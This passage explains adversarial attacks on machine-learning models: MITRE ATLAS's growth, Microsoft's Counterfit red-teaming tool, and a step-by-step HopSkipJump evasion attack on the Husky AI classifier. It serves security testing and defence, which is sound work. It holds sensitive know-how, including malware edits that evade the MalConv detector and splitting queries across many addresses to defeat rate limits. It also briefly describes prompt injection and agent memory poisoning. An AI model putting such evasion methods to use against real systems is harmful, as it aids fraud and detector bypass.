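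The answer changes greatly if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. Someone who gets a loan because of a model's error may well pay it back, but a fraudster will move the money abroad. If accuracy is still 95% and attacks still make up 1% of cases, but each successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model could lose almost 48 points of accuracy and still be no worse. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, so their advice against robust models for most companies depends on attacks being very rare.

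To find out how rare such attacks were, Raff and colleagues took most of their examples from ATLAS case studies, dropped those with no detailed account elsewhere, and added some well-known research papers that claimed to be realistic. They asked of each of the eight remaining examples whether anyone would have a reason to mount the attack, whether an easier method would work, and whether something other than a better model could stop it.

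| Case | What Raff and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|
| Malware that slips past Cylance's detector | A serious flaw, and a robust model is one of the few remedies |
| Copied translation service | Copying all the language pairs would take more work than building a new service |
| Clearview AI leak | Basic security failed first |
| Printed patch on a hat, to defeat face recognition | The patch draws attention to its wearer |
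| Proofpoint spam filter | Other parts of the product still worked |
| Fraud against a Chinese tax office | A real crime, which registration in person would have hindered |
| Bing accused of copying Google's search results | Little effect on Google, and no need for machine learning |
| Recorded noise that fools voice recognition | Works only in a room of known size; accepting calls only from registered phones would stop it |

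The Berkeley researchers copied a translation service for one pair of languages. A service with over 100 languages has about 5,000 pairs, and for each one a thief would need to collect real sentences and send them to the service. The resulting product would be slightly worse than the original, and the thief could be sued. These are strong reasons not to copy the service to compete with it, but weaker reasons not to copy one language pair to find sentences that the original will mistranslate, which the researchers also did.

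Raff and colleagues' choice of cases also affected their result. They removed Tay because people had carried out the attack by hand, and the shared ransomware files are not among their eight cases either. Both were poisoning attacks, and they were two of the three cases in which someone had apparently meant harm. Raff and colleagues then rated the chance of poisoning by outsiders as close to zero and reported that they could find no example of it. A company that builds a chatbot like Tay has reason to worry about poisoning whether attackers use software or work by hand.

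Counts of public cases are also hard to interpret, because a short list could mean either that attacks are rare or that nobody is looking for them. Siva Kumar and colleagues had found that most security engineers could not detect attacks on their models, and companies that do detect one may prefer not to disclose it. Clancy offered MITRE as a neutral party to which companies could report incidents in confidence.

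Raff and colleagues were less dismissive than their title suggests. They expected attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fixed their ordinary security problems, and advised banks, governments and companies that supply models to others to prepare now. They also recommended red-team exercises and listing plausible attacks on each model, which was the kind of work the matrix was meant for. They objected to expensive retraining, which the matrix had never prescribed.

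MITRE's later changes to the catalogue help show who mounts the attacks. By 2023 it described ATLAS as based on both real attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by red teams, a more modest claim than Microsoft's in 2020. In September 2025 it began to grade the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in a research setting, while one with stronger evidence gets a different grade, such as "demonstrated". Users can filter the matrix by grade, so an analyst who shares Raff and colleagues' doubts can hide the techniques that only academics have used.

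### ATLAS from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, MITRE renamed the matrix ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) and gave it an interactive website. The security company HiddenLayer dates the first release to June of that year. The matrix also became more closely linked to ATT&CK, the source of 14 of the 16 tactics counted in MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021). Each technique's page began to show how attackers in the case studies had used it.

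The table shows how the catalogue grew. The figures for November 2025 come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's list of changes.

| | October 2021 | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | 84 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | 56 |
| Mitigations | – | 26 | 32 |
| Case studies | 15 | 33 | 42 |

ATLAS has kept growing in 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and a faster process for analysing major incidents. The project it reports on ended its latest phase in April and added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Sixteen organisations contributed, including JPMorganChase, Siemens and Booz Allen Hamilton, the consultancy where Raff and Farris worked.

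Much of the material added since the 2020 matrix concerns language models and agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. *SoK* (2026), a study of prompt injection, lists many of these entries. In prompt injection, an attacker gives a language model instructions that override what its operator wanted, sometimes by hiding them in a web page or document the model will read. Other entries cover tampering with an agent's tools, planting false information in its memory, and prompts that copy themselves from one system to another.

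ATT&CK itself has now begun to cover attacks on AI, six years after Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for attacks on machine learning to be added. Version 20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to a report on a Japanese security news site (三村, 2026, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*).

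## How Counterfit was built and what it could attack

ATLAS describes attacks but has no code for running them. Microsoft supplied some of that code with Counterfit, an open-source tool released on 3 May 2021 (Mackie, *Microsoft Lets Orgs Test Their AI Systems by Attacking Them*, 2021). Microsoft used Counterfit to run techniques from the original threat matrix against its own AI services, and advised other testers to use the tool and the matrix together.

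Microsoft released Counterfit as a command-line program that ran existing attacks from two research libraries, ART and TextAttack, and connected the libraries to the target model. By writing a short piece of Python, a tester who had only a web address and a password for the model could use a library that required a model object in memory.

### Targets, attacks and frameworks

Counterfit's design has three parts. The target is the Python code that tells Counterfit how to query a given model. The attack is a method such as HopSkipJump, and the framework is the library that supplies the attack, plus the code that connects the library to Counterfit.

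In the May release, Counterfit wrapped each attack itself. Version 1.0, released in December 2021, made frameworks separate components that did most of the work, according to the release notes in Microsoft's *Public internal CF updates to public*. This November 2022 code update replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1 and shows much of the code of both.

For the photo-moderation service that replies only "accepted" or "rejected", a version 1.0 target would look roughly like this:

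```python
import numpy as np
from counterfit.core.targets import Target

class PhotoModeration(Target):
    target_name = "photo_moderation"
    target_data_type = "image"
    target_input_shape = (224, 224, 3)
    target_output_classes = ["accepted", "rejected"]
    target_classifier = "blackbox"

    def load(self):
        self.X = np.load("sample_photos.npy")

    def predict(self, x):
        scores = []
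        for photo in x:
            reply = send_photo(photo)
            scores.append([1, 0] if reply == "accepted" else [0, 1])
        return np.array(scores)
```

The tester still has to write `send_photo`, which turns an array of numbers into an image file, sends the file to the service and returns the reply. `load` runs when the tester selects the target, and here it reads some sample photographs. `predict` takes a batch of photographs and returns a row of scores for each. Because this service gives only hard labels, `predict` writes 1 for the class in the reply and 0 for the other.

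The tester writes `predict`, so the function can also log in to the service or pause between photographs to stay under a rate limit. Microsoft advertised this control over network traffic as a benefit for red teams.

### From the command to the model

Suppose the tester selects this target, chooses HopSkipJump and types `run`. Version 1.0 then does the following:

1. It takes a sample from `X`, the first one unless the tester chose another, and converts it to the form the library needs. ART gets an array of numbers in the declared shape, and TextAttack gets an array of strings.
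2. It sends the unaltered sample to the model and saves the answer for comparison.
3. It starts the library's attack, which produces altered photographs and asks for a prediction on each.
4. For every such request, a function called `predict_wrapper` calls the tester's `predict`, logs the query and passes the scores back to the library. This continues until the attack stops.
5. It sends the final photograph to the model, checks whether the predicted class has changed and records how long the attack took.

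By default, Counterfit treats the highest-scoring class as the model's prediction. A tester can replace this rule, for example if a bank's fraud detector raises an alarm whenever the fraud score passes 30%.

Counterfit's default logger only counts queries. If the tester types `set --logger json`, Counterfit saves each query to a file. Microsoft suggested that a client's data scientists could use these records to study how their model fails.

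### One prediction function, and attacks that need more

`predict` can serve both libraries because they need nearly the same thing. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's documentation, its black-box classifier needs a prediction function, the input shape and the number of classes, and Counterfit reads all three from the target. A thin wrapper around `predict` can provide the object that TextAttack needs, so the tester learns only one format. A single target still doesn't work with every attack, since HopSkipJump accepts images and tables of numbers but not film reviews.

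Attacks that need gradients, such as the fast gradient sign method, are a bigger problem because `predict` returns only the model's scores, not gradients.

Counterfit's code includes a placeholder model whose `loss_gradient` and `class_gradient` functions are empty. The placeholder lets Counterfit create an ART attack and read its settings without a real model, and Counterfit replaces it before the attack runs. A black-box attack can work with the tester's prediction function, but a white-box attack needs the model itself loaded into memory in a format that ART supports.

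A tester who had only a web address could get around this by extracting a copy of the model and running white-box attacks on the copy, as Pearce and Severi recommended. For models that return scores, version 1.1 added the option of estimating the gradient from pairs of noisy queries, much as Ilyas and colleagues did.

Version 1.1 checks that an attack suits the target's type of data before building it, but does not check whether the attack needs gradients. A tester can therefore choose a white-box attack for a black-box target and discover the mistake only when the attack fails.

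### The same commands as Metasploit

Microsoft copied Counterfit's workflow and vocabulary from tools that security testers already knew, and named Metasploit as one of them. The table compares the Metasploit port scan described earlier with a Counterfit 1.0 attack on a supplied model that recognises handwritten digits.

| Step | Metasploit | Counterfit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Load a library's attacks | Not needed | `load art` |
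| Choose what to attack | `set RHOSTS 10.0.0.5` | `interact digits_keras` |
| Choose the method | `use auxiliary/scanner/portscan/tcp` | `use HopSkipJump` |
| List its settings | `show options` | `show options` |
| Change a setting | `set PORTS 1-1000` | `set --max_iter 20` |
| Start | `run` | `run` |

A Metasploit user would recognise almost everything in Counterfit except the order of steps. Metasploit users normally choose a module first and then fill in the address, while Counterfit users must choose a target before they can select an attack. *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes the opening screen as "Metasploit-like", with a count of the available attacks and targets.

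Counterfit could also run a list of commands from a script, and its `scan` command ran several attacks in a row, repeating each as many times as the tester chose. The scan summary gave the share of attempts that succeeded, the number of queries and the settings behind the best result. Microsoft suggested repeating the scan after each round of fixes to measure progress.

Version 1.1 replaced the Metasploit-style commands `interact`, `use` and `set` with `set_target`, `set_attack` and `set_params`, which Microsoft considered more idiomatic. Frameworks now loaded automatically, and users could call Counterfit from their own Python programs as well as from the terminal.

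### Where the likeness ends

A Metasploit module that breaks into a machine usually exploits a known flaw in particular versions of a program. It may fail because the machine runs another version or has the patch installed. HopSkipJump searches for an input that the model gets wrong, and it may not find one. It is not tied to a flaw in any one model.

In the sample session Microsoft published with version 1.1, HopSkipJump attacked a classifier of satellite photographs. The attack first needed a random image that the classifier would put in a different class from the original photograph. It found none and gave up after about five seconds. Counterfit then printed "success: Attack completed", which meant only that the run had finished. A tester who read just the last line would have misunderstood the result.

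A failed search is also hard to interpret. The model may be robust, or the tester may have chosen a bad starting sample or stopped too early. Papernot and colleagues had raised a similar problem when they argued for standard versions of attacks. Repeated scans help, and version 1.1 included code that tries many settings to find those that need the smallest change to the input and the fewest queries. But against a paid or closely watched service, every extra attempt costs money or increases the risk of detection.

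A tester can run a Metasploit module with only a rough idea of how it works. Doing the same in Counterfit was risky because of its default settings. In version 1.1, the extraction attack CopycatCNN makes only one query by default, so the copied model would learn from a single image. The default factor for changing an image's brightness or contrast is 1, which leaves the image unchanged. A tester who accepted these defaults might conclude that the model had resisted the attacks when they had barely tested it.

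Setting up a target also takes work. Counterfit needs a Python class and sample data similar to what the model normally receives, whereas Metasploit needs an address. In an extraction attack, which trains a copy of the model, Counterfit sends the model only the samples in `X`, so a tester with ten photographs can send only ten. Microsoft admitted in the notes for version 1.0 that the first release had been difficult to use beyond its basic functions unless the user knew the code.

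Counterfit also changes what a tester can report to the client. A tester who breaks in with a Metasploit module can often name the flaw and the update that fixes it. After a successful Counterfit attack, the tester has an altered photograph and a record of queries. There is seldom a patch to install, and blocking that photograph would not stop another search from finding a new one. The client might instead hide the scores, limit the number of queries or retrain the model.

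### Three versions

According to the file dates in Microsoft's *Counterfit* repository, version 1.0 dates from 9 December 2021 and the large update that produced version 1.1 dates from 10 November 2022.

| | May 2021 | December 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Libraries | ART, TextAttack | ART, TextAttack, AugLy | ART, TextAttack, AugLy |
| ART attacks | Black-box evasion | Evasion, extraction, inversion and membership inference, both black-box and white-box | Same kinds |
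| Inputs | Text, images, tables | Text, images, tables, HTML, Windows executables | Text, images, tables |

At the launch in May, Microsoft said that testers could use the built-in attacks "to evade and steal AI models". But according to the notes for version 1.0, the first release supported only black-box evasion attacks from ART, which contradicts the claim about stealing. Embrace The Red also found that the tool concentrated on evasion and offered neither the fast gradient sign method nor backdoors. Testers who wanted to extract a model, as Pearce and Landers had done with Proofpoint's filter, had to wait until December or write the attack themselves.

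Microsoft announced the wider range of attacks and inputs in December. The list did not include poisoning, although it had come first in the 2020 vote on threats. Poisoning would have fitted Counterfit's design badly, because a Counterfit target mainly describes how to query an already trained model.

The December release also added AugLy's edits, which Microsoft called common corruptions. Testers use them to check whether ordinary changes, such as a crop or an emoji, alter a model's prediction. This is useful for a photo-moderation service, whose users may make such changes without knowing anything about machine learning.

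The wider coverage was less complete than the announcement suggested. Version 1.0 left out 21 of ART's attacks, almost all of them marked "error" in the code. One of the omitted attacks was Square Attack, which needs relatively few queries.

In version 1.1, the settings files for three extraction attacks classify them as "inversion", which could mislead anyone choosing attacks by category. The file for one membership inference attack lists no data types. Counterfit builds an attack only if its file lists the target's data type, so it would not have built this one for any target.

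### The supplied targets and attacks

The guide to Microsoft's *Counterfit* lists the targets and attacks that came with version 1.1. The 13 attacks on tabular data also appear among those for images. Counting these once, the guide lists 69 different attacks.

| Input | Supplied targets | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Film-review classifier | 19 from TextAttack |
| Images | Two classifiers of handwritten digits, one of satellite photographs | 19 from ART, 31 edits from AugLy |
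| Tables | Credit-fraud detector, two versions of a program that balances a pole on a cart | 13 from ART |

Almost half of the 69 are therefore AugLy edits. Counterfit labels at least 12 of the 19 ART attacks "open-box", its later term for white-box, but it labels all seven supplied targets "closed-box". The attack labels are not entirely reliable, because one of the 12 is a membership inference attack that needs only the model's predicted labels.

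The supplied targets are models stored in files on the user's own computer. They are good for practice because they cost nothing to query and nobody will block the user. But a beginner can't use them to learn how to log in to a remote service, handle a rate limit or convert a photograph into the format a company's system expects. Microsoft itself used a different, internal version built on the public tool. According to Microsoft's release notes, the internal version might have other targets, attacks and reports.

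Installation was another obstacle because Counterfit depended on several large libraries, each with its own requirements. Users following an early guide installed Anaconda, a Python distribution, and created a separate environment with Python 3.7. Version 1.0 worked with Python 3.7 or 3.8. It ran on Windows, but Microsoft warned that the individual libraries might not officially support Windows.

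According to the later guide for version 1.1, Counterfit supported Ubuntu Linux, or Windows with a Linux system running inside it, while direct support for Windows and Mac was unfinished. Users could avoid much of the local setup by running Counterfit on Azure, where Microsoft estimated setup would take five to eight minutes. They needed an Azure account, and a tester under contract might also need the client's permission to keep test data there.

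### secml-malware and other tools

Counterfit used attacks from ART that can produce inputs a real attacker may be unable to create, a problem the SpecterOps author had also met with disguised scripts. For example, the credit-fraud detector supplied with Counterfit takes 30 numbers that describe a transaction. ART can alter those numbers until the model classifies the transaction as legitimate, but a fraudster may be unable to make a real transaction that produces them. Matilda Rhode, a researcher at Airbus, welcomed Counterfit at its launch but said it was vital to understand which attacks on such measurements could work in practice.

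The University of Cagliari's *secml-malware* library (Demetrio and Biggio, 2021) solved this problem for Windows programs. It starts with malicious software and changes only parts of the file that don't affect what the program does. For example, every Windows program begins with a header left over from the older DOS operating system, and one number in it gives the position of the modern header. The library's Extend attack moves the modern header further along, corrects the number and fills the gap with bytes chosen to mislead the detector.

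Demetrio and Biggio tested the library on MalConv, a neural network from the research literature that initially detected all of their malicious samples. Extend reduced detection to 5% with access to MalConv's internals, and to 10% as a black-box attack with up to 500 queries. GAMMA, another black-box attack, copied data from harmless programs onto the end of the malicious ones and reduced detection to 12%. In the black-box test, MalConv still caught every sample when the attack simply added bytes to the end. The choice of edit made a large difference against MalConv, but commercial antivirus products may combine a model with other defences that MalConv lacks.

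The library also had its own command-line tool, ToucanStrike. Demetrio and Biggio wrote that they were integrating their work into Counterfit. Microsoft's announcement of support for Windows executables in December 2021 fits this plan, though it did not mention secml-malware. Version 1.1 of the public tool no longer has this support. It recognises only text, images and tables, and its list contains no attack on executables.

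Two other projects had already tried to make attacks on models easier to run. Clarence Chio presented Deep-pwning at DEF CON in 2016 as a Metasploit for machine learning, but it remained an experimental framework. PrivacyRaven, which the security company Trail of Bits released in 2020, concentrated on privacy attacks such as extraction and membership inference. Its users supplied a function that queried the model, much like Counterfit's `predict`. PrivacyRaven was ahead of Counterfit on privacy attacks until Counterfit 1.0, but Counterfit offered more evasion attacks and a terminal familiar to security testers.

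### The risk assessment framework of December 2021

Microsoft warned against relying too much on Counterfit in the same announcement that expanded it. The company wrote that an "overreliance" on academic adversarial machine learning "oversimplifies the problem in practice", and that organisations also had to secure the supply chain and management of their AI systems. Evtimov and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from studying a deployed Microsoft product.

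Microsoft therefore published an AI security risk assessment framework alongside the new version. The framework covers a system from data collection through processing and training to deployment. For each step, it describes the threats and recommends measures against them. An organisation compares these recommendations with what it already does, notes the gaps and tracks its progress in closing them. The framework also covers suppliers, backups and plans for recovering from a failure.

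Microsoft based it on existing security assessments because it thought security staff were already overwhelmed and could adapt familiar practices to AI. The company also wanted to involve the researchers who design a model, the engineers who build the data pipeline and the analysts who respond to incidents, since each group knows different things about the system.

Microsoft's attack on its own Azure service shows why Counterfit alone was not enough. Counterfit could have found inputs that the model misclassified, but it could not have discovered that an ordinary account could reach the model file and the training data. Testers also could not use the MITRE ATLAS framework alone to determine whether a particular photograph would fool a particular model.

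A security engineer at the Boston Consulting Group said the firm already followed best practices from the framework in systems it built for clients. This suggests the recommendations were practical, but it is not evidence that they prevented attacks.

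## One Counterfit attack step by step: the Husky AI image classifier

Johann Rehberger, a red teamer who writes the security blog Embrace The Red as wunderwuzzi, tried the first release of Counterfit over a weekend and published the results on 16 August 2021. The target was Husky AI, an image classifier Rehberger had built a year earlier to practise attacking and defending machine learning. Users upload a picture to a website and get back a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show a husky. Rehberger wanted to alter a photograph of a plush rabbit until Husky AI classified it as a husky.

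### Writing the target

Counterfit's `new` command created template files for a target. Rehberger filled in one function that loads the model and another that queries it. A shortened version looks like this:

```python
class Huskyai(ArtTarget):
    model_input_shape = (128, 128, 3)
    model_output_classes = ["husky", "not_husky"]

    def __init__(self):
        self.channels_first = False
        self.model = keras.models.load_model("huskymodel.h5")
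        self.X = load_photos()

    def __call__(self, x):
        image = x[0].reshape(1, 128, 128, 3)
        husky = float(self.model.predict(image))
        return [[husky, 1 - husky]]
```

Here `load_photos` stands for a longer passage of code that read 1,316 photographs from a folder, shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels and scaled their pixel values to between 0 and 1. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one photograph is a list of 49,152 numbers. The model outputs only a husky score, so the last line calculates the "not husky" score from it.

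The `channels_first` setting specifies whether an image's three colour values are stored before or after its height and width. Husky AI stores them after, but Counterfit defaulted to the opposite order and also rearranged images when saving them. Rehberger had to debug the resulting errors about mismatched dimensions, and warned readers to check this setting.

### From the first prediction to the altered rabbit

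With the target in place, the session needed only a few commands:

```
interact huskyai
predict --index 0
load art
use hop_skip_jump
show options
run
```

The `predict` command gave sample 0, the rabbit, a husky score of 0.02. Rehberger then loaded the attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), chose HopSkipJump and listed its settings. The explanations in the table follow ART's documentation, *art.attacks.evasion*, except for the last two settings, which Counterfit added.

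| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `targeted` | False | Accept any wrong class |
| `norm` | 2 | Measure the change as a straight-line distance |
| `max_iter` | 50 | Number of steps |
| `init_eval` | 100 | Queries for the first estimate of direction |
| `max_eval` | 1000 | Most queries allowed for any one estimate |
| `init_size` | 100 | Most random starting images to try |
| `sample_index` | 0 | Photograph to alter |
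| `target_class` | 0 | Class to aim for in a targeted attack |

Husky AI has only two classes, so "any wrong class" meant "husky". Rehberger demonstrated the attack with the default values and found it easy and fast. Counterfit saved the original and altered photographs, and the rabbit in the altered one was visibly distorted.

Some of ART's attacks crashed, including one called Threshold, which caused memory errors. Rehberger had not yet found out why.

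### How HopSkipJump works

HopSkipJump starts with an image that the model already classifies as a husky, even if it looks nothing like one. It then alters this image to match the rabbit photograph as closely as possible while keeping the husky label.

**Finding a start.** With the settings above, the attack generates up to 100 images of random coloured pixels and keeps the first one that the model labels a husky. This detail comes from Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*, which closely follows ART's version and has the same default settings.

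Somewhere on the straight line between the noise and the rabbit, the label changes from "husky" to "not husky". The set of all points where the label changes is the decision boundary. The attack first tries an even blend of the two images. If the model labels it "husky", the attack next tries a blend with one quarter noise; if not, it tries one with three quarters. Each query halves the stretch of line that could contain the boundary. For a photograph of this size, 15 queries narrow that stretch to less than a twenty-thousandth of the line, and the attack keeps the blend at its husky end.

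**Estimating a direction.** At the boundary, unlike elsewhere, a tiny change to the image produces a different label about half the time. Chen and colleagues use this to estimate which direction leads most directly into the husky region:

$$\hat g_t = \frac{1}{B_t-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B_t}\left(\phi(x_t+\delta_t u_b)-\bar\phi\right)u_b$$

Here $x_t$ is the boundary image at step $t$, and each $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1. The attack moves the image a small distance $\delta_t$ in each of $B_t$ such directions and queries the model each time. The function $\phi$ is 1 if the model classifies the result as "husky" and −1 otherwise, and $\bar\phi$ is the average of these values. Directions that keep the husky label count positively and the others negatively, so their sum $\hat g_t$ points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the husky region. Subtracting the average makes the estimate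 steadier when the image is slightly off the boundary and one label is more common than the other.

**Taking a step.** The attack moves the image in this direction, by a distance that starts at

$$\xi_t = \frac{\lVert x_t-x^{*}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where $x^{*}$ is the rabbit photograph and $\lVert x_t-x^{*}\rVert_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two images: square the difference between each pair of numbers, add the squares and take the square root. The new image is

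$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \xi_t\,\frac{\hat g_t}{\lVert \hat g_t\rVert_2}$$

If the model doesn't label the new image a husky, the attack halves $\xi_t$ and tries again. Once the model does, the attack runs a binary search along the line from that image to the rabbit to find the next boundary image, then repeats the process.

Moving away from the boundary helps the attack get closer to the rabbit, as an example with two numbers per image instead of 49,152 shows. The rabbit is at (0, 0), and the model labels everything above a height of 3 a husky, so the nearest husky is at a distance of 3, straight up. The attack has reached the boundary at (4, 3), which is 5 away from the rabbit. The best direction into the husky region is straight up, and the first step has length 5, so the image moves to (4, 8). The line from there to the rabbit crosses the boundary at (1.5, 3), only 3.35 away from the rabbit.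 A second step and search reduce the distance to 3.11.

A real boundary is curved, and the attack can settle at a point where every small move gives a worse result, even though a much closer image classified as a husky exists elsewhere. Chen and colleagues prove that the method converges to such a point when the boundary between two classes is smooth and the gradients are exact. They do not prove that this is the closest point overall.

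### About 24,700 queries for one image

Most of the queries go into estimating directions. In Holistic AI's code, the number at step $t$ is $100\sqrt{t}$, rounded down, or `max_eval` if that is smaller. The first step therefore uses 100 queries and the fiftieth 707. Over all 50 steps, this comes to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left\lfloor 100\sqrt{t}\right\rfloor = 23{,}883$$

The limit of 1,000 would take effect only at step 100, so neither it nor ART's default of 10,000 makes a difference here.

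Binary search adds 15 queries per step, and each step needs at least one more query to check that the new image is still classified as a husky. Including the queries used to find a starting image, the total is about 24,700, or more if the attack often has to halve its step size.

The name `max_eval` could easily lead a tester to make a serious mistake and read "1000" as the budget for the whole attack. Chen and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that the equivalent setting applies to each step separately, and that users who want a total must count the queries themselves. When amir1m asked how to get this figure from ART, in *Number of times model was queried by black-box evasion attacks*, one of the library's developers replied that it had no such counter and suggested wrapping the prediction function in one, as Counterfit 1.0's default logger did.

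The time that 24,700 queries take depends on how fast the service accepts them.

| Rate | Time for one image |
|---|---|
| 5 a minute | 3.4 days |
| 1 a second | 6.9 hours |
| 10 a second | 41 minutes |
| 30 a second, Google's limit for its image service | 14 minutes |

At the price of $2.40 per thousand predictions that Ilyas and colleagues cite, the image would cost about $59.

### Rate limits, alerts and retraining

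In September 2020, Rehberger tried limiting the Husky AI website to five requests a minute, with a small allowance for bursts. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* describes how, during simpler attacks, the server began to return "service temporarily unavailable" errors after a few calls, and Rehberger had to add pauses to the attack script. A Counterfit target for the website would need similar pauses. It would also have to recognise these errors, since treating them as "not husky" would corrupt the estimate of direction.

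The limit applied to each internet address separately, and Rehberger noted that a determined attacker could use many. HopSkipJump can split its queries among them because the nudges within one estimate don't depend on each other's results. Using 100 addresses would cut the time from 3.4 days to about 50 minutes.

An attacker can also stop early, because HopSkipJump starts with a misclassified image and uses further queries only to make it look more like the original. Setting `max_iter` to 5 would cut the total to about 930 queries, or roughly three hours at five a minute. A rate limit therefore does little to prevent a crude fake, though it makes a convincing one slow to produce.

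An alert could stop the attack much sooner. The first estimate sends 100 images that a person could not tell apart, so an alert for 50 near-identical uploads would go off during the first of the 50 steps. The attack also uploads pictures of random noise when searching for a starting point, which few genuine visitors to a husky website would do.

Retraining could have prevented the default attack from starting. When Rehberger first tested Husky AI, it classified a plain white image and many images of random pixels as huskies. According to Embrace The Red, he trained the model further on such images and then tried about 100,000 random ones, none of which scored above roughly 30%. Against that model, HopSkipJump would almost certainly have failed to find a random image classified as a husky in 100 attempts and returned the rabbit unchanged, much as it failed against Microsoft's satellite classifier.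 Because Counterfit returned a heavily altered rabbit, the model file that Rehberger loaded in 2021 probably still classified some random noise as huskies.

An attacker can easily get around this defence by starting from a real photograph of a husky. ART accepts a starting image, but Counterfit's settings did not include an option for one.

### Why the rabbit looked so distorted

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The table shows their median distances converted into the typical change to each number in an image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

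| Queries | Any wrong class | One particular wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 47 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 20,000 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

The right-hand column is probably the better guide to Husky AI. In the middle column, the change is invisible after 24,700 queries, but the model has 1,000 classes and the attack can use whichever of the 999 wrong ones is closest. Husky AI has only one wrong class for each image. The change of seven levels in the right-hand column can be visible on a plain background.

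Husky AI was not especially hard to fool, though. In October 2020 Rehberger had attacked the same rabbit photograph using ART directly, with access to the model's internals. According to Embrace The Red, the fast gradient sign method raised the husky score from 0.002 to 66% by changing each number in the image by up to 0.04, or about ten levels. The only visible change was a slightly off-white background. If the model was still similar in 2021, a mildly altered rabbit photograph could have fooled it, but HopSkipJump failed to find one.

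The attack may have settled at a poor point on the boundary. If so, another run from different noise could have done better. The code also ends with a step away from the boundary and, unlike the published algorithm, doesn't then search back towards the original. That can leave the image up to 14% further from the rabbit than necessary.

A third possibility is a mistake in the target code. Rehberger's query function scores only `x[0]`, the first image in each batch. This works if Counterfit sends one image at a time. But ART's HopSkipJump sends up to 64 at once by default, and if Counterfit passed on such a batch, the first image's score would have been used for all of them. The estimates of direction would then have been nearly useless, but the attack would still have finished and produced a misclassified image.

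Rehberger expected other settings to improve the result. Pearce and Severi made a similar point in their talk that year, calling the parameters of evasion attacks "make-or-break".

### A local file in place of the website

The target loaded the model from a file on the computer running Counterfit, so the attack bypassed the Husky AI website and faced no rate limit, network delay or risk of detection. Rehberger said a real attack should go through the website and planned to cover this in a later post, but the blog's list of Husky AI posts up to May 2024 does not include one.

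The website would also have changed the images. Rehberger's earlier script for uploading pictures rounded every pixel value down to a whole brightness level. For its first estimate, HopSkipJump changes each pixel value by only about a tenth of a level. After rounding, roughly nine in ten values would stay the same and the rest would change by a full level. The model would therefore have labelled slightly different images from the ones the attack generated, making the estimate less accurate.

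With the model file available, HopSkipJump was also an inefficient choice. In September 2020, Embrace The Red reported that 40 steps of an attack using the model's gradients had brought the rabbit's score to nearly 90%. An outsider might have been able to get the file too. In Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, Rehberger listed model theft as an accepted risk and explained that only a file size limit had kept the model off GitHub. A real company would probably guard its model more carefully, but *Machine Learning Attack Series*, Rehberger's November 2020 overview of the series, warns that weak access controls and exposed passwords put AI systems at risk too.

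### The skill that Counterfit did not replace

Counterfit saved Rehberger from writing the code that sets up and starts an ART attack, but that code is short. An example notebook for ART, *classifier blackbox.ipynb*, runs HopSkipJump against a user's own prediction function in a few lines of Python. Counterfit would have saved Rehberger more work with each further attack on the same target, since he could have switched attacks with a single command.

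Setting up the target was the harder part, because Rehberger had to know the size of the images, the order of the colour values, the range of the numbers and the meaning of the model's single output. Rehberger knew all this from building Husky AI and already had more than a thousand suitable photographs. A tester hired to examine someone else's classifier would have to find out these details first. Even after spending much of the previous autumn attacking this model by hand, Rehberger still ran into crashes and mismatched dimensions.

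Choosing the attack took judgement too. Husky AI returned a score, which HopSkipJump doesn't use. In September 2020 Rehberger had written a short script that blackened one random pixel at a time and kept each change that raised the score. It got the rabbit past 50% in 451 queries, less than a fiftieth of what HopSkipJump needs at its default settings. The comparison slightly favours the script, which stopped as soon as the label changed and did nothing to hide the black pixels. But the script would have been the better choice for someone who only wanted the rabbit classified as a husky, and Counterfit's list of settings gave no indication of this.

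Newer tools have shortened the process further. Dreadnode, an AI security company, documents a single command that runs HopSkipJump against a web address, and users can also request an attack in plain English. They still have to describe the service's inputs and outputs first.

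## How Microsoft and others used Counterfit, and why PyRIT followed it

Rehberger attacked a practice model and published nearly every step. Microsoft's AI red team used Counterfit on commercial products but published much less about the results.

### Microsoft's red team

When Microsoft released Counterfit in May 2021, it wrote that its red team "routinely" used the tool against the company's production AI services. Some developers were also trying it on systems that had not yet launched.

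Pearce said on Microsoft's podcast that year that the team worked in two ways. If a product was unfinished, or an attack on it could do serious harm, the team contacted its developers and set up a formal project with a timetable and rules of engagement, which say what testers may attack and how. If the product was already on sale, Pearce usually picked it from the Azure website, set it up in the team's own account and attacked it there. Either way, the developers got a report with recommendations. The second method was a fair test of what an outsider could do, since the team started with roughly the same access as a paying customer.

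Pearce knew how to run an attack, and several colleagues on the team were experienced data scientists and machine learning engineers who understood the algorithms in depth.

One of Pearce's examples was expense fraud. An employee spends $20, changes the 2 on the receipt to a 3, claims $30 and keeps the extra $10. Pearce did not explain whether a person could see the change, so this could have been evasion, if a person would still have read $20, or an ordinary forgery that the software failed to catch, if the altered receipt visibly showed $30.

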